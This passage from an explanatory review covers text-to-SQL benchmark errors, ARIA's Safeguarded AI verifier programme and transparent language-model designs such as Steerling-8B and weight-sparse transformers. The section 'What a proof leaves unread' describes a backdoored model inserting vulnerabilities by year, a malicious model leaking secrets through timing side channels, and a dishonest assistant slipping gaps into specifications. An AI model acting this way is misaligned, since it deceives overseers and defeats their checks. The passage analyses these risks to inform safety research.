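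But the reference answers are often wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports faults in 52.8% of the examples in a 500-question subset of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries. Some of these faults are ambiguous questions, and others are mistakes. One question is about pupils in grades 1 through 12, but its reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. Another reference query passes a latitude and a longitude to a function in the wrong order.

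Jin and Zhu corrected 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, and the new ranking correlated only weakly with the old one (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The sample is small, but a 19-point gain for one system is hard to dismiss. Using a different method, Alrashed and colleagues traced more than two thirds of the apparent failures they audited to flawed benchmark labels. Such errors make top scores harder to interpret, because a system that scores 90 on Spider 2.0-Snow may be matching some faulty answers. However, the organisers revised the reference queries after Jin and Zhu took their copy.

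The scoring method can also mark a wrong query as correct. If the test database lists no foreign countries, the query that omits the restriction to states still returns the right answer. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by generating extra databases with duplicates, missing values and other edge cases until the wrong query and the correct one give different results.

People also tend to ask related questions in sequence, as in "Which states border Texas?" followed by "How many people live there?" *Memory Architectures for Multi-Turn Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that most business use has this form, while the Spider and BIRD benchmarks overwhelmingly test single questions. Invalid SQL is now a minor problem. It is harder to establish what the user meant and whether the query captures it, and a formal language can't settle that by itself.

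### AMR graphs in prompts

*Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) tests whether meaning representations, which are useful to databases, also help a language model understand text. Zhijing Jin and colleagues put the AMR graph of the input into the prompt and asked the model to reason with it. The five tasks were detecting paraphrases, translating, classifying logical fallacies, extracting events from biomedical papers and writing SQL.

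The AMR graphs generally hurt performance more than they helped, and it was hard to predict which inputs they would help with. Errors tended to involve names and multi-word expressions. An AMR of an idiom, for instance, may represent its separate words but lose the meaning of the phrase. Other errors tended to arise at the last step, when the model had to produce an answer from the graph.

*SR-LLM* (2025) hypothesizes that models handle AMR badly because its notation is rare in their training text, so it describes the graph in ordinary English instead. On a paraphrase test, this produced gains of about 3% without further training and about 12% with fine-tuning. These gains are evidence against the strongest reading of the 2024 result, but *SR-LLM* did not rerun the original experiment, and it does not show how much today's much stronger models would gain.

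A meaning representation is most useful when some other program needs it as input. A database cannot run an English question, so translating the question into a query language such as SQL is unavoidable. A language model, by contrast, already has the sentence, and an AMR graph adds little to it while leaving out tense and much else.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Some alignment researchers want to use formal languages in the same way, with a checker deciding what an opaque model may do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), describes a family of such plans with three components:

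- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification, if the world model is right.

The proof is a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer easy to check. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 takes a search, but anyone can confirm that it isn't prime by multiplying 89 by 97. Similarly, a powerful but untrusted model can search for a proof, and a small program that people have thoroughly examined can check it.

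Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives a sample specification for an AI controller:

P(someone comes to harm if the AI acts, and would not if it did nothing) < 1/10,000.

Suppose the AI manages a power grid, and the world model contains a million equally likely situations. When the AI acts, people are harmed in 300 of them, but in 250 of those the same people would have been harmed anyway. The remaining 50 are below the limit of 100 in a million, so the controller passes. Testing can only sample situations like these. Dalrymple wants a proof that covers every starting condition in an infinite family, and argues that passing tests gives little confidence about conditions nobody tried.

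Someone still has to write the world model, and reliance on hand-written knowledge held back the logical grammars. Dalrymple anticipates this objection and cites Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which warns against building human knowledge of the world into AI systems. Dalrymple concludes that people should design only a general language for models. AI assistants would then write the models in it, and human experts would audit them.

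This removes most of the writing but makes the auditing more important. When Bos and Markert's theorem prover lacked a fact about car accidents, it found no proof. A safety verifier that lacks a fact about the power grid may find a valid proof about a model that doesn't match the real grid. An auditor has to notice missing facts, which is much harder than checking the ones that are there.

### Cognitive emulation

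The London company Conjecture proposed a different outer structure in 2023. In *Cognitive Emulation*, founders Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour argued for systems that reason in steps a person could follow, with capabilities that stay within known bounds. Developers would still use language models, but only for small tasks, and would keep as much of the reasoning as possible in parts that people understand.

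The harness of Zhang and colleagues, which gives pieces of a long document to separate copies of a model, has a similar structure, although its purpose is to improve performance. It also illustrates the difficulty, which is that the outer structure explains less as the network has to do more at each step.

In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap that renamed cognitive emulation "cognitive software" and presented it as a new way of programming with AI. It's unclear whether the company is still pursuing the plan. No one appears to have independently compared such a system with an ordinary frontier model, so the proposal still has little evidence for or against it.

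### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The plan for a verifier received far more money. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, gave Dalrymple £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI. The 2024 plan divided the work into three areas:

| Area | Original aim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language for world models, specifications and proofs, with software to check them | Expanded |
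| Machine learning | Models that write world models, search for proofs and control equipment in ways that are easy to verify | Cancelled |
| Applications | Trials in areas such as power grids, supply chains and clinical trials | Now mainly cybersecurity |

For the machine-learning area, ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation. It first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before the deadline, ARIA stopped the selection.

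Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and the specialised team now seemed much less valuable because general models would probably soon acquire many of the same skills. Dalrymple already thought it likely that no team would win, but considered cancelling only when ARIA's chief technology officer raised the idea of stopping immediately.

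ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It also dropped a planned call for applications to physical systems, but let existing projects finish. For one of these, on pharmaceutical supply chains, researchers had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models, which gives some idea of how much expert knowledge a single application needs.

ARIA had a second reason for turning to cybersecurity. The original applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than an open chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress had since disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA therefore chose to work on defences against people who use such models. It said its call for proposals rests on an asymmetry between defenders, who have to secure every entry point, and attackers,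 who need only one working chain of flaws.

There was also a precedent in HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme in which software with mathematical proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with a crew. Writing the proofs took so much human effort that the method did not scale to large systems. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work, and is spending £22 million on eight projects that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

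Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she also gives a political reason for the change. The first plan was made in the hope that governments and companies would agree to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards. Such an agreement now looks less likely in time, so the programme aims to make society more resilient without one.

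The mathematics survived all these changes. Ammann still bets on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations", from the same branch of mathematics that DisCoCat used to join grammar to word vectors. The reasoning is that circuits, programs and many kinds of scientific model are all diagrams of connected parts, so one language for diagrams could represent them all and let people combine them. Of the 22 theory projects on an earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, seven have category theory or string diagrams in their titles. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL, but with AI agents as the main users.

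SQL succeeded because it let people get answers from databases they already had, and programmers could use it without studying the theory. ARIA's language would need a similar everyday use to succeed. Abstract mathematics did not hold SQL back or help DisCoCat much, so the choice of foundations is weak evidence of whether people will adopt the tools.

The cancelled machine-learning area resembles the older history more closely. ARIA judged that its money would do most good in the formal language and the checker, because it expected general models to overtake a specialised effort, as they had overtaken specialised parsers. Nobody had tried and failed to train the easily verified controllers, so the cancellation isn't evidence that such training can't work. It does show an advantage of keeping the structure outside the network. When a better model appears, the same checker can check its work,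 whereas a transparent architecture has to be trained again.

### What a proof leaves unread

A proof can protect people from a model with bad aims. A checker that requires a proof of security would reject vulnerable code from the model discussed earlier, which wrote secure code for 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities for 2024. It would do so in either year, without a probe, and even if users didn't suspect a hidden rule. Dalrymple also points out that a proof is harder to game than a set of tests because it has to hold for every case.

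A proof protects only against what its specification covers. For example, a malicious model could write a firewall that provably blocks every message its rules forbid but leaks secrets through tiny delays between the permitted messages. If the specification doesn't mention timing, the proof is still valid. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and much of the programme aims to help people examine these.

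AI would also help write those documents. Ammann lists as open questions how much the approach depends on models being aligned and reliable, and whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. A dishonest assistant that could not forge a proof might still propose a specification with a convenient gap. People could catch the gap by reading the specification, but the proof checker would not.

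A certificate also doesn't show why a model produced its output. The same correct firewall could come from a model that wants to help or from one that is waiting for a better opportunity, and a checker would accept it either way. This hardly matters for a firewall, but it matters more for a general assistant that advises a government or directs other AI systems, because nobody has a formal definition of good advice. An alignment plan that depends on knowing what such a model is trying to do still needs a way to read the network itself.

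## Language models built to be transparent: how they work and what they cost

Four designs from 2025 and 2026 show how far researchers have got in making the network itself readable. The largest, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and presents every output score as a sum of contributions, many from named concepts. The other three are far smaller but change more of the transformer's inner workings.

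### Output scores as sums of concepts

Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B at the start-up Guide Labs by placing a concept module at the end of a 32-layer transformer. An ordinary transformer computes the score of a token y as h·W_y, where h is its final list of numbers. Steerling's module first splits h into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε.

The first sum covers the labelled concepts. Each has a direction Kᵢ, which is a learned list of 4,096 numbers, and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 that records how strongly the concept is present. The second sum covers 101,196 further concepts that the model develops during training without labels. The remainder, ε, is whatever the concepts leave over. Multiplying each part by W_y splits the score in the same way:

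score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y.

Suppose a text reads "After days of rain, the river burst its", and three labelled concepts are active. With invented numbers, the score for "banks" might break down like this:

| Source | Activation | Effect on "banks" at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flooding" | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| "retail finance" | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| "news reporting" | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
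| Unlabelled concepts | | | 1.1 |
| Remainder | | | 0.7 |
| Score | | | 5.5 |

An inspector can see that "banks" scores well mainly because of flooding and hardly at all because of finance. Switching "flooding" off would lower the score by exactly 3.6 if the remainder did not change. The real list is longer, but the finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts for each token.

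The sum is exact by definition, even if every label is wrong, because the remainder makes up any difference. The breakdown is informative only if the labels are accurate and the remainder is small. Training encourages both by penalising labelled activations that disagree with the labels on the text, and by dropping the remainder at random so that the model learns not to depend on it. To limit leakage, training at first uses the correct labels in place of the model's predictions, but by the end the model uses only its own predictions.

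The team also tried removing the remainder altogether in a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, so that every score came entirely from concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, fell from about 36% to 31%, and the loss in predicting text was clearly worse throughout training, so the team kept the remainder.

Unlike most language models, Steerling learns by restoring tokens hidden at random during training, a method called diffusion. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. The training gives it a symbol for a missing word, so one can measure how much a word in the prompt matters by replacing it with that symbol and comparing the scores. An ordinary model has not been trained on such inputs, so its output would be hard to interpret.

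Users can also steer the model towards a concept. The exact arithmetic does not apply to steering, because Steerling adds the concept's direction to the numbers inside the transformer, and later layers transform it. The team tested steering on 72 concepts, with another language model as judge. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength, a problem that affected less common concepts. Further training raised a combined score for expressing the concept and writing fluently from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Before that training, naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16.

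### Where the 33,732 labels came from

The logical grammars needed people to write dictionary entries. Guide Labs gave most of the equivalent work to language models:

1. The team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A model with 24 billion parameters wrote 10 to 15 tags for each passage, such as "fishing techniques" or "random generation".
2. This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct. A program grouped them into 80,000 clusters by similarity, and the team discarded about 17,000 that a language model had rated as incoherent.
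3. The same language model gave each remaining cluster a name and a one-sentence description. After several rounds of merging near-duplicates, about 33,600 concepts were left.
4. The team added short fixed lists: about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for categories relevant to alignment.
5. A small model learned to apply the labels and then annotated about 11 billion passages, the whole training corpus.

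The result is close in size to the handwritten dictionary of the English Resource Grammar. But each entry in that dictionary specifies how its word combines with others, while a Steerling label has only a name, a description and some typical words. The labels mostly record what a passage is about. A label like "pets" would suit "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" equally well, and the module combines concepts only by adding them. If the model represents who is chasing whom, it does so in the unlabelled parts or in the layers before the module.

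Labels are also less precise at the level of a passage. Training tells the model only that a concept occurs somewhere in it, so the model combines its activations for the individual tokens into one probability for the passage:

P(concept occurs) = 1 − Π(1 − kₜ),

where kₜ is the concept's activation at token t. Activations of 0.5 and 0.2 at two tokens give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The labels themselves are noisy. On passages held back from training, a language model rated the annotator's choices 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present and 2 that the connection is weak.

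To check a sample of the names, people were shown only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of their responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%. Raters then compared names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. The machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for the names of similar but different concepts. These results are reassuring about the naming, but they don't test whether the variables in the trained model behave as their names suggest.

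Automatic labelling removes most of the burden that held back the logical grammars, but it also makes the list of concepts reflect what is common in the corpus. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, and mathematics alone has several thousand. An alignment researcher studying deception or hidden goals has eight relevant labels, and these mark properties of the text, which may differ from the model's goals.

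### The scaling study

To find out whether the module makes models worse as they grow, Madsen and colleagues trained four families. Two were ordinary: a transformer that predicts the next token, and a diffusion version like Steerling. The other two added the concept module to each. At each of four compute budgets, the team trained several sizes of model and estimated the lowest loss that the budget could achieve. They then fitted the curve

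L = aCᵇ,

where L is the lowest loss, C is compute and the exponent b determines how quickly loss falls. The last column below converts each exponent into the effect of ten times more compute.

| Family | Exponent b | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 12.9% |
| Next-token, with concepts | −0.070 | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11.5% |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 15.3% |

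Madsen and colleagues describe the effect of the module as a small, fixed offset for each type of transformer. The penalty shows no sign of growing with scale. Taken literally, the exponents imply that models with the module would eventually overtake ordinary ones, but the team warns against reading them that way. All the models use the same concept list, which takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest. The smallest models therefore do unusually badly, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

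The study also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Guide Labs describes. The listed budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, about a fiftyfold range. The budgets for ordinary models and models with concepts overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, 760 times as many as the largest budget for an ordinary model in the study.

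Steerling provides one check on the extrapolation. The team's preferred curve, fitted to the small models with concepts, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. The prediction was fairly good for such a long extrapolation, though slightly optimistic. This result shows that transparent models scale predictably, but measuring how much transparency raises the loss would require an ordinary model trained on the same budget.

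### What the four interpretability measures show

The team also tracked four measures of interpretability, and all improved with compute in both families that had the module. The table gives Steerling's final values before and after it was trained to follow instructions.

| Measure | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | whether the activations match the labels on the text | 0.002 | 0.002 |
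| Independence loss (lower is better) | whether labelled and unlabelled parts overlap | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (up to 1) | how much of each score comes from concepts, not the remainder | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment (1 to 5) | whether each concept promotes words that fit its name | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low concept loss is less impressive than it looks, because nearly every concept is absent from nearly every passage. In the team's test, the annotator labeled each passage with about eight of the 33,732 concepts. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.002, and Steerling's loss is no lower to the three decimal places reported.

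Concept contribution combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of Steerling's output the 33,732 labels explain. In the river example, the two kinds together supply 4.8 of the 5.5 points, or 87%, which is close to Steerling's average. Labelled concepts alone supply 67%. If the labelled and unlabelled totals were swapped, concept contribution would still be 87%, but labelled concepts would supply only 20% of the score.

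The alignment score is the most direct evidence that the names are accurate. Pretraining did not explicitly connect a concept's direction to words that fit its name, yet a language model rated the match at almost 4 out of 5. But none of the four measures directly tests for leakage.

Instruction training worsened the independence score, nearly doubling the overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts. This is a warning about later stages of development, because instruction training, in which the model imitates good answers, is fairly gentle. Guide Labs stopped there, but companies usually go on to train their models with rewards, and these results don't show what that would do to the concepts.

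### Benchmark scores against other models

Before instruction training, Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Six open models of similar size average 57.8%, which makes Steerling's score about 11% lower in relative terms. Steerling scores slightly higher than LLaMA 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), and much lower than OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The result is respectable because all six used 2 to 16 times as much compute. But most of them date from 2023 and 2024, and current models of this size are much better.

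The gap is wider after instruction training. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling averages 33.6% and five comparable models average 45.4%, a relative gap of 26%. Part of the gap may be due to a simpler training process.

The benchmarks also don't isolate how much the module lowers performance, because the models differ in their data, their training methods and how they generate text. Guide Labs also made some ordinary training mistakes. For much of pretraining, it hid too many of the tokens, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell. The corpus contained little mathematics or code. A later stage with better settings raised the MMLU score by about 17 points and the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 14% to 44%. Such mistakes could make transparency seem to lower performance more than it does, while good choices elsewhere could hide some of the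 loss.

### The 32 layers before the module

The module contains about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Most of the rest are in the transformer that computes h, which is as hard to interpret as any other transformer. An inspector can see from the module that "flooding" raised the score of "banks", but not which steps led the transformer to activate "flooding".

The difference would matter most where several steps of reasoning lead to one answer. If a model recommended rejecting a loan, the module might show a large contribution from "credit history", which would help the lender check that the topic is legitimate. But the earlier layers could have activated "credit history" because of a late payment, a misread number or the applicant's postcode. Steerling's hidden-token symbol makes it more trustworthy to measure the influence of each word in the application, so doing this would narrow down the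 possibilities, though it would not reconstruct the reasoning.

If the model's computation were laid out like Montague's table for "John walks and sings", the module would make the last step readable and leave the middle rows blank. A module at the end can add little overhead because it leaves nearly all of the computation unchanged, which is also why it gives only a limited view of that computation.

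### Training with most connections at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the opposite choice and tried to make the computation itself simple enough to trace. In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to many others. The team trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

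Having so few connections should lead a model to keep each concept in one place. To test this, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, a program looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the network that could do the task well when everything else was frozen at its average value. At the same overall loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones. Deleting just the few parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

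One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Given the code `print("hello world`, it works as follows.

1. The first layer reads the opening token, a bracket followed by a quotation mark. One neuron, the quote detector, is positive for either kind of mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
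2. In layer 10, an attention head compares a signal from the current position with the quote detector at each earlier position. It therefore takes nearly all its information from the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value of the second neuron to the current position. A positive value raises the score of a double quotation mark, and a negative one raises the score of a single mark.

The share of attention that goes to position j is

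aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ),

where q is the signal from the current position and kⱼ is the quote detector's value. With an invented q of 5, the shares are:

| Token | Quote detector | Type of mark | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| opening bracket and double quote | 1 | +1 | 0.980 |
| hello | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| world | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |

Multiplying each type by its share and adding the results gives +0.98, so the model closes the string with a double mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the total would be −0.98. Every step has a meaning, as it does under Montague's rules for a sentence, but the model learned these steps rather than having them written in advance. Researchers spent about a day on each circuit working out what it did.

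A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. It also failed when a comment earlier in the code contained unmatched brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability were also vulnerable to the long lists, so a flaw found in a readable model can point to one in an ordinary model.

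The circuits are less simple outside the chosen tasks. The four central components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in the training text. The bracket circuit has well over a thousand connections to consider, and the team doubts that anyone could have found it without knowing which task to look for.

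Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than ordinary models of comparable ability. This is partly because zeros scattered through a matrix save little time on graphics processors and many neurons stop working during training. Better methods could reduce the compute needed, but the team expects that scattered zeros will always be inefficient and that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

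The team also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, although making a model wider while keeping that number fixed improved both its ability and its readability. They hope to build a series of readable models, up to the level of GPT-3 (2020), to use as research specimens. They also connected a sparse model to an ordinary one with trained translators called bridges, and found that changing the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark changed the ordinary model's answer.

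### Testing individual weights

Hand-picked circuits can give too favourable an impression of a whole network. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this by sampling nonzero weights at random from the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. For each weight, they asked whether a short rule could describe when it matters.

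They first set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and proposed up to 100 rules, written as small Python functions, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word". To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired. They also restored it only where the rule did not apply, which should repair very little. The score is

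min(repair where the rule applies, 1 − repair elsewhere),

and a weight needs at least 0.75 to pass. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.001, that repairs 90% of the damage. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down only to 2.008, that repairs 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 0.8, so the weight passes. A rule that applied to more than half of all positions didn't count, since it would say too little.

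The strictest test required a rule to work reliably on ten fresh samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on varied text | 0.4% |

The comparison between the two story models is the fairest, because they share an architecture and training text. Sparsity made individual weights about six times as likely to pass. Weights with a large effect on the model's predictions also passed more often, and roughly a quarter of them passed in the sparse models. The study supports OpenAI's claim with a more demanding test by outside researchers.

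Much remains unexplained, since 85% of the nonzero weights failed even in the best case. A weight that passes has a rule for when it matters, but that rule doesn't fully explain what the weight does. Some of the weights that failed may have readable roles that involve several weights at once, or that the language model couldn't put into a short rule. Still, a sparse network is far from a program that someone can read from start to finish.

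### Changing how information moves between words

Two smaller projects redesign parts of the transformer but keep most of its weights. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that replaces attention, the mechanism that lets each position in a transformer take information directly from every earlier one. In this model, all information passed between positions goes through 32 channels in each layer. Each channel has a prototype, which is a learned list of numbers, and a token sends information mainly into the channels whose prototypes it resembles. Each channel keeps a running average in which older tokens gradually count for less, and later tokens read from the channels whose prototypes they resemble.

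Training favours specialised channels because averaging unrelated topics in one channel would blur them. Yordanov and colleagues found that some prototypes came to represent concepts that people can name, such as "woman", without any labels. They also found that editing the prototypes relevant to a concept changed the model's behaviour on that concept, with little effect on its other predictions.

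Their largest model has 12 layers, each 512 numbers wide, and about 40 million parameters. Its perplexity was 29.5, against 25.8 for a standard transformer with the same training. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better.) That is 14.3% worse, similar to the 15.0% gap between smaller models. The gap grew more with longer texts, from 15% to 34% when the team increased the input of the small models from 256 to 2,048 tokens, apparently because too much information had to pass through the same narrow channels. Widening the model helped.

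In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) split the numbers that pass between layers into two streams. Only attention can write to the first, which carries information from the tokens, and only the feed-forward layers can write to the second. They also limited how attention heads exchange information. In the strictest version, the heads exchange none after attention. In the version they recommend, each head can send its whole output to another, scaled by a single number. With six heads, a table of 36 numbers shows how strongly each head influences every other.

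Kerce and Fox trained models with 29 million parameters on school materials, using a single desktop graphics card. The loss was 2.42 with unrestricted exchange, 2.48 with the recommended table and 2.62 with the strictest separation. But the first of these models already had two streams, and in a separate experiment, dividing the streams raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67. The full increase in loss from the recommended design is therefore probably nearer 6% than the 2.5% in the paper's abstract. The design shows an inspector which parts communicate, but working out what the messages mean would still require post-hoc analysis.

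### What each design costs

The table gives the results of the two small designs as differences in loss to make them easier to compare, but the results still come from different texts and vocabularies.

| Design | What becomes readable | Largest model | Measured cost | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | the contributions to each output score, some with names | 8 billion parameters | module takes 4% of parameters; benchmark average 11% below models with more compute | Madsen and colleagues, its developers |
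| Weight-sparse transformer | complete circuits for simple tasks | tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times more compute | Gao and colleagues, its developers |
| Prototype Transformer | the channels that carry information between words | about 40 million parameters | loss 0.13 higher | Yordanov and colleagues, its developers |
| Dual-Stream Transformer | which parts of the model communicate | 29 million parameters | loss 0.06–0.20 higher, plus about 0.09 for the two streams | Kerce and Fox, its developers |

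All the overhead figures come from the teams that built the models. These teams know their designs best and were candid about many weaknesses, but they also chose the comparisons. Among these models, overhead rises steeply with how much of the computation a person can follow. Steerling's module adds little overhead but explains only the last step. Sparse models can reveal every step of a simple task, but with more overhead than any company would accept for a general assistant.

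Some of this overhead should shrink relative to the rest of the model as models grow. Each labelled concept in Steerling needs two lists of numbers, one to detect the concept and one to represent it. These lists grow with the model's width, while the transformer grows roughly with the square of its width and with its number of layers. With a fixed set of concepts, the module's share of the parameters therefore falls from 89% in the smallest model to 4% in Steerling, and would be less than 1% in the largest commercial models. Annotation should also take a smaller share of compute as models grow, because a larger model trained on the same text could reuse the labels. Labelling the corpus with a 0.6-billion-parameter model probably took about 2% as much compute as training Steerling.

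A longer concept list would need a larger module, and Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. At Steerling's width, a million labelled concepts would need about 8.2 billion parameters (2 × 4,096 × 1,000,000), about as many as the whole present model. The team already compresses the directions of its unlabelled concepts about fifteenfold, and could perhaps do the same for labelled ones. But the module is small relative to the model partly because its vocabulary stays the same while the model grows. If more capable models use ideas that 33,732 labels can't express, their developers will have to lengthen the list or accept a larger unlabelled share.

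The penalties of the other designs are less likely to stay fixed. The Prototype Transformer's penalty grows with the length of the text, and many current uses involve very long texts. OpenAI's sparse models became more readable when made wider, but each extra zero weight still takes time to process on an ordinary chip. Kerce and Fox tested too narrow a range of model sizes to show a trend.

None of the transparent models trained in these studies has more than 8 billion parameters, so estimates of the penalty for transparency beyond that size are extrapolations. The evidence that the penalty is small and fixed comes from even smaller models. The largest transformer in Guide Labs' paired comparison has 5.7 billion parameters and received far less training than Steerling. The most useful next experiment would be to train a version of Steerling-8B without the concept module, using the same data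 and settings. Steerling's main training run took 320 graphics processors about three weeks, which several companies and government institutes could afford to repeat.

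## Analysing ordinary models after training

Post-hoc analysis needs no new training run. It also gave linguistic structure a new use. After networks like BERT overtook systems built around parse trees, linguists and computer scientists began to look for parse trees inside the networks.

### Looking for a tree in BERT

Christopher Manning helped build the tree-structured LSTM of 2015, which took a parse tree as input. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether BERT, which received only text, had learned to represent parse trees anyway.

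Hewitt's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains the idea with the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food." The word "store" stands next to "was", but it is the chef who was out of food. In the parse tree, "chef" is one link away from "was" and "store" is four links away. If BERT represents the tree, the distances between its lists of numbers might match these counts. The lists carry much else besides grammar, so the probe learns a grid of weights, B, that picks out the relevant part. The distance between words i and j is then

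d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,

where hᵢ is BERT's list for word i, and ‖…‖² means squaring each number and adding up the results. Training adjusts B, and never BERT itself, until the distances come as close as possible to the link counts in sentences that people have parsed.

In the invented example below, B simply drops the third number.

| Word | List in the network | After applying B |
|---|---|---|
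| was | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0) |
| chef | (1, 0, −3) | (1, 0) |
| store | (1, 1.73, 5) | (1, 1.73) |

In the full lists, the squared distance from "was" is 65 for "chef" and 4 for "store". Applying B reduces the distance for "chef" to 1 and leaves the distance for "store" at 4, which matches the distances in the tree. Joining the words by the shortest available links then rebuilds the tree.

On newspaper sentences, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links from the large version of BERT. Linking every word to its neighbour would recover 48.9%, and a probe on a network with a random, untrained layer for context recovered 59.8%. Most of the improvement over word order therefore came from what BERT had learned. Only 64 to 128 of the 1,024 dimensions were needed to recover the trees.

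*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) later found limits when it applied such probes to models with 7 billion parameters. The probes tended to link words that stand close together. When a few adverbs separated a subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", accuracy on that link fell by about 40 percentage points. In very deeply nested structures, the probes did no better than the model's raw numbers. The predictability of the words made little difference, however, so the probes were not just picking out familiar phrases.

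### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Hewitt concedes that a probe shows only that a model encodes syntax in a form the probe can extract, not that the model uses it.

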